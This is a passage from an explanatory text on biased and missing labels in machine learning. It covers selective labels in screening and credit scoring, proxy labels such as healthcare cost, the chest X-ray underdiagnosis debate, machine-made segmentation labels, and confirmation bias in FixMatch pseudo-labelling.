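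The correction also assumes that the labelled ill patients are typical of all ill patients. If they come from a specialist hospital and have unusually advanced disease, the likelihood ratio is wrong too, and no shift will correct it.

### Only tested patients have labels

Often the only patients with labels are those whose doctors ordered a biopsy or a scan, not a sample chosen for labelling. Researchers call their labels selective labels. The consequences depend on why the other labels are missing. *Reliable Semi-Supervised Learning when Labels are Missing at Random* (Liu, Zachariah and colleagues, 2018) explains the three standard possibilities with the example of medical screening.

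- Labels are missing completely at random if screened and unscreened people are alike on average. A hospital that draws names from a hat achieves this.
- Labels are missing at random if the two groups may differ, but people with the same recorded features have the same risk whether or not they were screened. For example, doctors might screen mostly older people, but choose among people of the same age by chance.
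- Labels are missing not at random if screened people have a different risk from unscreened people with the same recorded features. This happens when doctors respond to something that isn't in the data, such as a patient who looks unwell.

In a hypothetical group of 200 patients with identical records, doctors tested 100 and found that 30 were ill. If the other 100 results were missing at random, about 30 of the untested patients would be ill too. But if the doctors were good at picking out ill patients to test, only 20 of the untested might be ill, or only 5. The data would be the same in every case, with results for 100 patients and none for the other 100. Adding a million more untested patients would show in greater detail what untested patients look like, but not how many are ill.

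If 5 of the untested patients are ill, doctors found 30 of the 35 ill patients, or 86%. If 20 are ill, they found 30 of 50, or 60%. If the first rate holds for men and the second for women, doctors are missing far more ill women, and no one could tell from the records. Without any assumption about how doctors chose whom to test, the number of ill patients among the untested could be anything from 0 to 100. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) similarly concludes that an auditor checking whether an algorithm achieves the best possible balance of accuracy and fairness has to consider every set of missing labels that could be true.

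Selection can reverse a model's ranking of patients. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) examines models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Some heart conditions show up clearly on an ECG, but others, such as unstable angina, may not. A doctor may send a patient with a normal ECG for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive test of the heart's arteries, because of worrying symptoms or blood results that the model isn't given.

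In an invented example, 1,000 patients have a normal ECG, and 100 of them have a heart condition that the ECG doesn't show. Doctors test 90 of those 100, because they have symptoms, and 45 of the other 900. Another 1,000 patients have an abnormal ECG, and 30% of them have the condition. Doctors test 90% of this second group, whether or not they have symptoms.

| | Ill among the tested | Ill among the untested |
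|---|---|---|
| Normal ECG | 67% | 1.2% |
| Abnormal ECG | 30% | 30% |

A model trained on the tested patients learns to treat a normal ECG as a sign of danger. This is true for those patients, because doctors tested the ones with normal ECGs for another reason, but it is badly wrong for everyone else. A prior-shift correction can't fix this because it doesn't change how the model ranks patients by risk.

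Schubert and colleagues found this pattern at an urban teaching hospital. They trained three models on catheterised patients to predict which of them would need a stent or bypass surgery, with AUROCs of 0.74 to 0.77. For untested patients, they checked the predictions against serious heart problems and deaths over the next 30 days. The AUROCs were 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing. These events are an imperfect substitute for a diagnosis, since a patient with undiagnosed disease may be fine for a month and an event can have other causes. But the results also varied by condition, as we would expect if the explanation is right. Models trained at another hospital to detect three kinds of heart attack had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71 among the untested patients, while one trained to detect unstable angina had an AUROC of 0.31.

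### Unequal testing

If doctors test one group less often than another, the group's illnesses are more likely to go unrecorded. In *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) call a difference in testing rates between groups disparate censorship, and use undertesting for cases where one group gets fewer tests than another at the same level of risk. Many research projects then record every untested patient as healthy, so untested patients who are ill get the wrong label.

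In one simulation, doctors tested patients from two groups if their risk was above a threshold. If the groups were alike in every relevant way, undertesting one of them caused no gap in AUROC. When the higher-risk group faced a higher threshold, the gap grew with the difference in thresholds. When the lower-risk group was undertested, the gap never exceeded 0.01, even when nearly all of that group's positive cases went unrecorded. However, a model with a good AUROC can still underestimate the risk of everyone in the group.

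*Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) compared laboratory testing of Black and White patients in about 880,000 emergency visits at two American teaching hospitals. The study then matched each Black patient, where possible, with a White patient of the same age and sex who had the same complaint and urgency score. The figures below are for the Boston hospital, and those for the Michigan hospital were similar.

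| Test | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count, before matching | 69.6% | 60.5% |
| Complete blood count, after matching | 63.0% | 61.3% |
| Blood culture, after matching | 10.3% | 9.5% |
| Troponin (a sign of heart damage), after matching | 17.2% | 19.3% |

Matching removed most of the gap in how often patients got blood counts, and Black patients were more likely to get a troponin test. The remaining differences are small, but the one in blood cultures could matter. If each culture were equally likely to find an infection, about 8% fewer infections would be on record for Black patients than for similar White patients. The study can't show whether one group got too few tests or the other too many, and it didn't measure the effect on any model.

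UK Biobank, a research project, tested the blood of about half a million British volunteers when they enrolled, so researchers can count the diagnoses that doctors miss. *The Label Is Not the Disease* found that 19% of people whose blood was in the diabetic range had no record of diabetes. The figure was 32% for reduced kidney function and 62% for anaemia. Doctors were more likely to record anaemia in non-white people and in people from the poorest areas, even when the anaemia was equally severe. Researchers therefore can't assume that a disadvantaged group always has the most missing diagnoses.

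### Borrowers who never got a loan

Lenders have the same problem, because they see whether an applicant repays only if they approve the loan. A model trained on these loans learns about people whom an earlier model or loan officer considered safe. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias* that the missing labels are missing at random if a scoring model alone makes the decisions and the lender still has all its inputs, but not if staff sometimes overrule the model, for example because of a debt-related court judgment that isn't among its inputs.

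Reject inference is the lending industry's name for guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved. In its simplest form, the lender trains a model on approved applicants, uses it to assign pseudo-labels to the rejected ones, and then trains a new model on everyone. In a version called parcelling, the lender assumes rejected applicants are riskier than approved applicants with the same score. If 10% of approved applicants in a score band default, the lender might assume 15% for the rejected ones and label 15 of every 100 as defaulters. The extra five come from the lender's judgement, just as the 5 or 20 ill patients above would have to come from a doctor's.

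Reject inference guesses the labels of rejected applicants, so a lender can't test it on approved ones. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes the proper test as a comparison on an unbiased sample that includes both kinds of applicant, with real outcomes for all of them. Kozodoi and colleagues had such a sample because a lender had approved some loans at random. They found that reject inference, even in their own more careful version, could improve a scoring model only modestly. Better evaluation helped more. They added rejected applicants to the test data and repeatedly drew their outcomes at random from prior estimates of their risk. Using this method to decide what share of applicants to approve raised profit by about 8%, although the method relies on those prior estimates being reasonable.

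Selective labels also make it hard to check whether a lender is fair. The lender's records are enough to compare approval rates between groups, but comparing how often each group's reliable borrowers get a loan requires knowing which rejected applicants would have repaid. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) examines using a second model to fill in those outcomes, which makes the result depend on how good that model is.

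Some applicants are also hard to assess because their credit files contain little information. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, linked the credit reports of 50 million Americans to data on mortgages and on the borrowers' backgrounds. Rejected mortgage applicants have no mortgage outcomes, so they looked at whether those people repaid other debts, such as car loans. The AUROC of a widely used credit score was 7% to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants than for others. Training a separate model for each group barely helped. About half of the gap came from what was in the credit files, including thin files, which record few loans or only a few years of history. In Chen and colleagues' terms, much of the problem is noise, so lenders need better information about these applicants more than a better model.

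A noisy credit score can be perfectly calibrated and still exclude people who would be worth lending to. The lender from the previous section should refuse anyone with a default risk above 17%. Suppose 100 applicants have short credit histories. Half have a 10% risk and half have a 30% risk, but their files contain too little information to tell them apart. A calibrated model gives all of them a 20% risk, so the lender refuses everyone, including the 50 low-risk applicants who would get loans if their files were fuller. Blattner and Nelson estimate that making credit scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. People who can't get a loan also can't build up a credit history, so their scores stay noisy.

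### Corrections and what they assume

Reweighting is the most common correction for selective labels. It gives tested patients more weight if similar patients are rarely tested. Suppose 200 patients have an abnormal scan and 800 have a normal one. Doctors test 80% of the patients with abnormal scans and find 48 of those 160 ill. They test 20% of the patients with normal scans and find 8 of those 160 ill. Among the tested patients, 17.5% are ill. But each tested patient with an abnormal scan represents 1.25 patients, and each one with a normal scan represents 5. The weighted number of ill patients is 48 × 1.25 + 8 × 5 = 100, so the estimated prevalence among all 1,000 patients is 10%.

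Reweighting works if the labels are missing at random, so that tested and untested patients with the same kind of scan have the same risk. It also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient has some chance of being tested. If doctors test only 1% of a group, each tested patient represents 100 patients, and a single unusual result can distort the estimate. If they test nobody in a group, there is no one to reweight. A lender that refuses everyone below a certain score has this problem with all the applicants it rejects.

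Schubert and colleagues simulated their reversed rankings and tried to correct them by reweighting. Weights based only on the model's inputs didn't prevent the reversal. Weights based on the true chance of being tested restored the ranking, but they included information that the simulated doctors had and the model didn't. Researchers rarely have all of that information in practice.

Doubly robust estimators combine the weights with a model that predicts the missing outcomes. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the outcome model is right. But both normally rely on the same recorded features, so both can be wrong if doctors act on something that isn't recorded. Kozodoi and colleagues add that the method is awkward for credit scoring, partly because it needs an error for each individual loan and so can't estimate an AUROC.

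Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, offer another way to handle unequal testing. Their method gives each untested patient a probability of disease instead of labelling them healthy, then repeatedly updates the model and these probabilities, accounting for how likely each patient was to be tested. In one simulated setting, the typical AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.66 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. Training only on tested patients did slightly better, at 0.82, but among models with similar AUROCs, the new method usually left a smaller gap between the groups. The method assumes that the recorded features include everything that causes the disease and that group membership affects only who gets tested. Like reweighting, it can't learn about kinds of patients that doctors never test.

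Random testing requires the fewest assumptions. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, point out that when investigators choose cases for labelling uniformly at random, the labels are missing completely at random, regardless of what doctors would have done. The sample can be fairly small. *The Label Is Not the Disease* compared two uses of blood tests from a random 10% of the people in its training data. For diabetes and kidney function, training a model directly on those tests worked as well as using them to correct for unrecorded diagnoses, and for anaemia it worked better.

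But someone has to pay for the tests, or for the defaults when a lender approves loans at random. A hospital can offer a blood test to a random sample of patients, but it can't justify doing the same with cardiac catheterisation. A simple random sample also brings back the problem of the 20 minority patients. The hospital can avoid this by choosing 100 patients at random from each group, then weighting each group by its share of the population when it needs an overall figure.

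## Labels that are wrong about some groups

A hospital can have a recorded answer for every patient and still train an unfair model, because the answers may be wrong more often for one group than for another. Researchers call this label bias. It pushes the model's predictions up or down for a particular group, whereas random mistakes that affect everyone alike make the model less accurate.

Suppose 20% of the men and 20% of the women at a clinic have a disease, but doctors diagnose 90% of the men who have it and only 60% of the women. The records then show the disease in 18% of men and 12% of women. A model that predicts risk from sex alone will learn to give men a risk of 18% and women a risk of 12%. If the threshold for treatment is 15%, doctors will treat the men and not the women, although both have a true risk of 20%. The model is perfectly calibrated against the records for both groups,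 so a calibration plot drawn from those records can't reveal the mistake. Adding records for another million patients diagnosed the same way would only confirm the 18% and the 12%.

### Healthcare costs in place of healthcare needs

A label can also be accurate but measure the wrong thing. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the one people care about, usually because it is easier to get. The best-known example is in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019).

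Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated health problems extra appointments and a dedicated nursing team. These programmes are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to find the patients who need them most. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer and colleagues studied one of the most widely used tools, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of risk scores for its programme, and asked primary care doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

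The algorithm calculated each score from the previous year's insurance claims, and race wasn't among its inputs. Its purpose was to predict health needs, but its training label was the total cost of a patient's care. Obermeyer and colleagues could therefore check the same score against both cost and illness. If *R* is the score and *Y* is an outcome, their test of calibration across the two groups is whether

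$$E[Y\mid R,\ \text{Black}] = E[Y\mid R,\ \text{White}]$$

Black and White patients with the same score should have the same average outcome. Whether they do depends on which outcome we choose for *Y*.

| Outcome for patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
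| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The algorithm was close to calibrated across the groups for cost, but not for illness. At the programme's cut-off score, Black patients had about 26% more chronic conditions than White patients. They also had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and worse kidney function.

The reason is that the hospital's Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less to care for than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. They had lower costs for surgery and specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of insurance can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that difficulties with transport, work and child care, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' attitudes to Black patients may contribute, but they didn't measure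 how much each did.

An auditor who compared only average scores would have missed this. Black patients had slightly higher scores on average (52nd percentile versus 50th), and their care cost 12% more. But they had 58% more active chronic conditions, so their scores should have been even higher. To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically identified for the programme from 17.7% to 46.5%.

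### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, with the same method and inputs but different labels. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. Each model scored patients it hadn't trained on, and the table describes the 3% with the highest scores.

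| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The share of Black patients nearly doubles from the first row to the last. A model that predicts illness is somewhat worse at finding a health system's most expensive patients than one that predicts total cost. But the two models found almost the same share of avoidable costs, which are the costs a care programme might reduce.

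The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It comes from diagnoses in the records, so if doctors miss more illness in Black patients, even the last model underestimates their needs. The blood tests and blood pressure readings don't depend on a doctor's diagnosis and show a gap in the same direction, which is some reassurance that the gap in illness is real.

Doctors made the final decisions about enrolment, but they corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had drawn the same number of patients at random from each level of the score, the figure would have been 18.3%. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised it to 29.2%.

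The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the manufacturer on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, without a new kind of model or any special fairness technique.

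Similar proxies are common outside medicine. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing algorithms that predict recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch different groups, and hiring algorithms that predict supervisors' ratings, which may be prejudiced. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of police who are more likely to decide unfairly that people from minorities have violated their parole. A model calibrated to those decisions can still preserve their bias.

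### The chest X-ray dispute

It is fairly easy to see that cost isn't the same as need. When the label is a diagnosis, researchers can find it much harder to tell whether a gap between groups comes from the model, the label or something else.

Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on three large public collections of chest X-rays. MIMIC-CXR comes from a Boston hospital, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital and ChestX-ray14 from the research hospital of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Together they contain 707,626 images. Besides labels for particular diseases, the images have a "no finding" label, which applies if none of the disease labels does. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease whom the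 model wrongly gives "no finding". (The "positive" result here is a healthy one, so they also call this a false positive rate.)

In the Boston data, the rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The pattern for age and sex was similar at Stanford. In the NIH data, however, men and people over 80 had the highest rates. This may be partly due to chance, because the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from people over 80, and partly because the NIH hospital admits only patients with illnesses its researchers are studying.

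Groups with more underdiagnosis tended to have less overdiagnosis, in which the model predicts a disease in someone who has none. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was selectively labeling people in these groups as healthy. If it had simply been worse at reading their X-rays, both kinds of error should have increased.

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) replied in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis* that different disease rates could produce the same pattern. In the Stanford data, 7% of White women over 40 had the label "no finding", compared with 21% of Black women under 40. If an X-ray feature is five times as common among people with no finding as among people with a disease, then by Bayes' rule the probability of no finding is 27% for a woman with that feature in the first group and 57% for one in the second.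 Neural networks can infer race from X-rays, so a model could learn this difference even if race isn't an input. If it reports "no finding" whenever the probability is above 50%, it will miss disease in the younger Black women with that feature, but not in the older White women. This would happen even if every label were right and every probability were calibrated.

Bernhardt and colleagues distinguish three ways data can differ between groups. Population shift is a difference in who the patients are, such as their ages, and prevalence shift is a difference in how common each disease is. In both cases, the same signs on an X-ray can still mean the same disease, so researchers can correct for the difference by resampling or reweighting the data, or by adjusting the thresholds. The third is annotation shift, their term for label bias. If radiologists record a faint shadow as disease in men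 but as "no finding" in women, the model learns a different rule for each sex, and the best remedy, perhaps the only one, is to relabel the images.

Their most important objection is that any label bias in the training images is also in the test images, because Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues split each collection at random. In an invented group of 200 women, 100 are ill, but radiologists recorded 30 of the ill women as "no finding". The table compares a model that has learned to copy these records with one that is always right.

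| | Copies the records | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Ill women called healthy | 30 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Underdiagnosis, measured against the records | 0 of 70 | 0 of 70 |
| Overdiagnosis, measured against the records | 0 of 130 | 30 of 130 |

The harmful model gets a perfect score, and the model that makes no mistakes appears to overdiagnose women. This example doesn't explain Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues' findings, because the groups in question had less overdiagnosis, not more. But it does mean their test could have understated or missed real underdiagnosis, and that a gap measured this way doesn't measure how many ill patients a model would miss.

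Another weakness of the labels was that software had extracted them from radiologists' written reports. For "no finding" in the Stanford data, the software's F1 score against radiologists' own labels was only 0.76. (F1 combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value, and 1 is perfect.) Both sides agree that this is a problem. Seyyed-Kalantari, Liu and colleagues had earlier described such labels as "silver" at best in *CheXclusion* (2020), and the 2021 paper warned that nobody had tested how well the software worked for different groups of patients.

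Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published a reply to the criticism, parts of which their original paper had already addressed. They acknowledged that labels from clinical records could contain the same bias as the model's predictions. They also knew that disease rates differed between the groups, but argued that a group shouldn't face more missed diagnoses just because fewer of its members are ill. Their results show why people might disagree about this. Among patients to whom the model gave "no finding", women and younger people were less likely to be ill than men and older people. A doctor could therefore rely more on a "no finding" for a young patient, even though the model was more likely to give that result to ill young patients than to ill older ones.

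They were sceptical about setting a separate threshold for each group. Small groups provide too little data to set one accurately, the number of thresholds grows quickly when groups combine age, sex, race and insurance, and people don't always describe their own race consistently. Equalising underdiagnosis in this way could also create large gaps in overdiagnosis between groups.

In a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and colleagues (2022) made the related point that researchers must account for other differences between patients before attributing a gap to group membership. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) later accounted for some of these differences in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. They tested 117 chest X-ray models, one for each combination of 13 findings and nine pretrained image networks,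 and compared racial groups separately within the Boston and Stanford hospitals.

No model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital. But the rate of false alarms for a finding such as pneumonia (the false positive rate) differed significantly between racial groups in 107 of the 117 models at Boston and 54 at Stanford. In the median Boston model, the group with the highest rate had 12 more false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding than the group with the lowest. The difference was still significant in 88 models when Lotfinia and colleagues compared only patients at the same hospital, in the same age band and with the same X-ray view, so age and view don't fully explain it.

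These results suggest that the models rank patients about equally well in each group, and that the gaps arise when the same threshold is used for everyone. The evidence for equal ranking is weaker than "no significant difference" might imply, because in the Boston data the test could typically detect only AUROC gaps larger than about 0.08. Lotfinia and colleagues also used the labels that came with the collections, so they couldn't tell whether those labels were biased. If the labels are biased, choosing thresholds that equalise the measured error rates won't equalise the number of ill patients the model misses. Checking for this bias would require labelling the X-rays again or finding out what happened to the patients.

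### Training on machine-made labels

The X-ray software worked from a radiologist's report, but for other tasks a model creates the labels directly from the image. This is especially tempting in segmentation, where the label is an outline of a tumour or organ that an expert may need an hour to draw. Researchers often call expert outlines gold labels and machine-made ones silver labels.

The usual score for an outline is the Dice score, which measures its overlap with a reference outline. The computer counts voxels, the small blocks that make up a three-dimensional scan:

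$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

TP is the number of voxels inside both outlines, FP is the number inside only the model's outline, and FN is the number inside only the reference outline. If a radiologist marks 100 voxels as tumour and a model marks 90, including 80 of the same voxels, then TP is 80, FP is 10 and FN is 20. The Dice score is 160/190, or 0.84. A perfect match scores 1, and outlines that don't overlap at all score 0.

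*Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (Parikh, Das and Feragen, 2025) used MAMA-MIA, a collection of breast MRI scans from 1,506 women with cancer. Every tumour has two outlines, one from a group of 16 radiologists and one from a model trained on other data, so researchers can check the model's outlines against the radiologists'. The same team's companion audit, *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?* (2025), found that the model's outlines had an average Dice score of 0.81 for the youngest women and 0.86 for the oldest. The difference remained after adjusting for which of the four original studies a scan came from. Age explained only about 1% of the variation in scores, so many young women had better outlines than many older women.

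Parikh and colleagues then trained new models on data from 349 women from each of three age groups. One model learned from the radiologists' outlines and another from the machine-made ones. The table gives each model's average Dice score against the radiologists' outlines.

| Age group | Trained on expert labels | Trained on machine-made labels |
|---|---|---|
| Young (40 or under) | 0.730 | 0.680 |
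| Middle | 0.733 | 0.713 |
| Older (55 or over) | 0.770 | 0.746 |
| Gap between best and worst | 0.040 | 0.066 |

Training on machine-made labels lowered scores for everyone, but they fell about twice as much for young women as for the others, and the gap grew by 66%. Parikh and colleagues don't give a margin of error for that increase, but it is uncertain because each gap could be off by about 0.03 in either direction, judging by how much scores varied between patients.

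Parikh and colleagues also examined why a gap of 0.040 remained even with expert labels. Each age group was the same size, so the gap wasn't caused by the model seeing fewer young women. Nor was it caused by young women having more of the difficult cases, because it was still 0.036 when each age group had the same mix of 143 easy and 206 hard cases.

The third explanation they rejected was that the model depended on a small number of very good labels. To test this, they replaced the radiologists' outline with the machine-made one wherever the two were already close, first for young women and then for older women. They report no meaningful effect, but the evidence here is less convincing. The gap barely changed in the first test, at 0.042, but rose to 0.057 in the second because the scores for older women improved. The share of women with a Dice score above 0.8 remained about as unequal as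 before, though. Since the replacement labels were all nearly right, the test can't show what happens when labels are badly wrong.

Parikh and colleagues conclude that young women's tumours are harder to outline in ways that counting hard cases doesn't capture. The tumours were 66% larger on average and varied more in size. Young women also tend to have denser breast tissue, which can hide the edge of a tumour from both radiologists and models. If this conclusion is right, collecting more labels of the same kind won't close the gap, but using cheap labels can still widen it.

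### Testing against machine-made labels

Researchers can also use machine-made labels as the reference labels for scoring a model. Parikh and colleagues took the model trained on expert labels and rescored the same predictions against the machine-made outlines. The gap between young and older women rose from 0.040 to 0.056. They call this the "biased ruler" effect. The machine-made outlines were less accurate for young women, so the model was more likely to lose points for correctly outlining a young woman's tumour than an older woman's.

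In *False Confidence*, Juni, Feragen and Parikh (2026) found a different distortion in MRI scans of the neck. They used CSpineSeg, a collection of 1,255 scans in which the task is to outline the vertebrae and the discs between them. Experts labeled about 40% of the scans. The collection's creators trained a model on those and used it to label the rest, and nobody reviewed the model's labels.

No scan in CSpineSeg has both expert and machine-made labels, so Juni and colleagues trained a model only on expert labels and used its outlines as machine-made labels for 76 test scans that already had expert ones. They then trained the model they wanted to audit on a mixture of both kinds, and scored its predictions for the 76 scans twice, once against each kind of label.

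| Reference labels | Average Dice score | Gap between age groups | Spread within age groups | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.897 | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0 of 63 |
| Machine-made | 0.973 | 0.006 | 0.014 | 11 of 63 |

Of the 63 tests for differences by sex, race and age, 11 were significant, all of them for age. The spread is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from scan to scan. When the model was compared against the machine-made labels, it looked much more accurate and the age gap was less than a quarter of the size, but the gap became statistically significant.

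Both models had learned partly from the same expert labels, so they tended to make the same mistakes. Scoring one against the other mostly measures how similar they are. An expert's outline differs from a model's for many reasons unrelated to the patient's age, which makes the scores vary. Most of that variation disappeared when the reference was a near-copy of the model, so a small but consistent age trend was easier to detect. The oldest patients had the lowest scores with either reference, probably because worn discs and bones are harder to outline.

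The fourfold fall in spread isn't a full explanation, because the gap shrank by about the same factor. The test for age differences uses only the order of the scores, so moving every score four times closer to the average wouldn't change the result. The order must have become more closely related to age. The evidence also changed less than the different conclusions suggest. Before correcting for multiple tests, the age trend had a *p*-value of roughly 0.03 with expert labels and 0.003 with machine-made ones. A *p*-value below 0.05 usually counts as significant, so there was already some sign of a trend with expert labels.

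The machine-made labels in this experiment weren't the ones that came with CSpineSeg, but they seem to have been very similar. With the collection's own labels, the model had an average Dice score of 0.947 on the full test set of 228 scans and 0.897 on the 76 scans with expert labels. It must have averaged about 0.972 on the other 152, nearly the same as the 0.973 in the experiment. Anyone who tests a model on CSpineSeg without separating the two kinds of label will therefore overestimate its accuracy.

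Machine-made labels had opposite effects in the two studies. In the breast scans, they made the model look worse than it was and exaggerated the age gap. In the neck scans, they made the model look better and shrank the gap, while making it look more certain. This is probably because the breast labels came from a model trained on other data, with its own weaknesses on young women, while the neck labels came from a close relative of the model under test, which shared its weaknesses. A serious shared weakness, such as missing part of the spine in one group of patients, would go undetected because the two models would agree.

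Juni and colleagues recommend scoring models against expert labels, stating where the labels came from, and reporting the size of a gap as well as its statistical significance. They also warn that if a model's scores are much higher and vary much less against machine-made labels than against expert ones, the machine-made labels are probably too similar to the model to test it fairly. Their own study found no racial difference, but only about 20 of its 76 patients were Black, so this is weak evidence that none exists.

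### Looking for label bias without expert labels

All these checks need some expert labels for comparison. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) propose a way to look for suspicious labels without them. They train a model on part of the data, apply it to images it hasn't seen, and repeat this until every image has a prediction. They then flag each pixel where the model confidently predicts a different class from the label. A prediction counts as confident if its probability is at least as high as the model's average probability for that class among pixels labelled as that class.

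An auditor can compare the share of flagged pixels between groups and see which way the labels seem to be wrong. For example, if most flagged pixels for darker-skinned patients lie just outside the outlines of their skin lesions, the annotators may have drawn those outlines too tightly.

The method depends on the model's confidence being reliable. Parikh, Frank and colleagues warn that a flagged pixel may reflect a systematic error or poor calibration in the model instead of a bad label. The method can also miss bad labels. If annotators draw every outline too tightly for one group, and the model can identify which patients belong to it, the model may learn to draw tight outlines for that group. Its outlines would then match the biased labels, and the auditor would have nothing to flag.

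## How training on its own predictions makes a model overconfident

In semi-supervised learning, a model produces pseudo-labels for itself while it is still training, unlike the models in the previous section, which had already finished training when they produced labels. Its mistakes can therefore become part of its own training data. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call the result confirmation bias. The model learns from its own wrong predictions, becomes more confident in them and then becomes harder to correct.

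Accepting only confident predictions is the usual safeguard, but training on pseudo-labels tends to make confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

### One training step

Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, describe a simple method that many later ones build on. One training step goes as follows.

1. The computer picks 64 labelled images and 448 unlabelled ones.
2. It makes a lightly altered copy of each unlabelled image by shifting it slightly and, half of the time, flipping it.
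3. The model predicts a probability for each class. If the highest is at least 0.95, that class becomes the image's pseudo-label. Otherwise the image has no effect on this step.
4. The computer makes a heavily altered copy of each accepted image, for example by distorting the colours and blanking out a square.
5. The model makes a prediction for the heavily altered copy, and the computer adjusts the model to bring that prediction closer to the pseudo-label.

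The model also learns from the 64 labelled images in the usual way. FixMatch repeats this about a million times and makes new pseudo-labels at every step.

Training works by reducing a number called the loss, which is larger when predictions are further from the labels. For FixMatch it is

$$\ell = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} H\bigl(y_b,\,p(\alpha(x_b))\bigr) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{\mu B}\sum_{b=1}^{\mu B} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\max(q_b)\ge\tau\bigr]\,H\bigl(\hat q_b,\,p(\mathcal{A}(u_b))\bigr)$$

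The first part covers the *B* = 64 labelled images, where *x* is an image, *y* is its true label, α is a light alteration and *p* is the model's prediction. The second part covers the μ*B* = 448 unlabelled images *u*, where *q* is the model's prediction for the lightly altered copy of an image, *q̂* is the most probable class in *q*, and 𝒜 is a heavy alteration. The filter in square brackets equals 1 if the model's confidence reaches the threshold τ = 0.95, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ sets how much the second part counts, and Sohn and colleagues usually set it to 1.

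*H* is the cross-entropy. When the label is a single class, it equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 90%, 0.69 at 50% and 2.30 at 10%, and it reaches zero only at 100%.

The second part divides by all 448 unlabelled images, including the rejected ones. Early in training, few predictions pass the filter, so the true labels have most of the influence. The pseudo-labels gain influence as the model becomes more confident.

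The heavy alterations are essential because they make the model recognise an image under harder conditions than those in which it chose the pseudo-label. Sohn and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. When they used light alterations for both copies, accuracy peaked at 45% and then fell to 12%. With the heavy alterations and 250 labels, FixMatch reached 95%, compared with about 58% for a model trained on the labels alone.

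### Why confidence rises even for wrong predictions

Suppose a model classifies scans as "healthy" or "ill". One unlabelled scan shows a tumour, but the model gives the lightly altered copy a 96% probability of being healthy, so "healthy" becomes the pseudo-label. The model gives the heavily altered copy an 80% probability of being healthy. The loss is −ln 0.80, or 0.22, and training reduces it by raising the 80%. With the true label, the loss would have been −ln 0.20, or 1.61, and training would have lowered the 80%. Because the loss for an unlabelled scan doesn't use the true label, training raises the model's confidence in the pseudo-label whether it is right or wrong.

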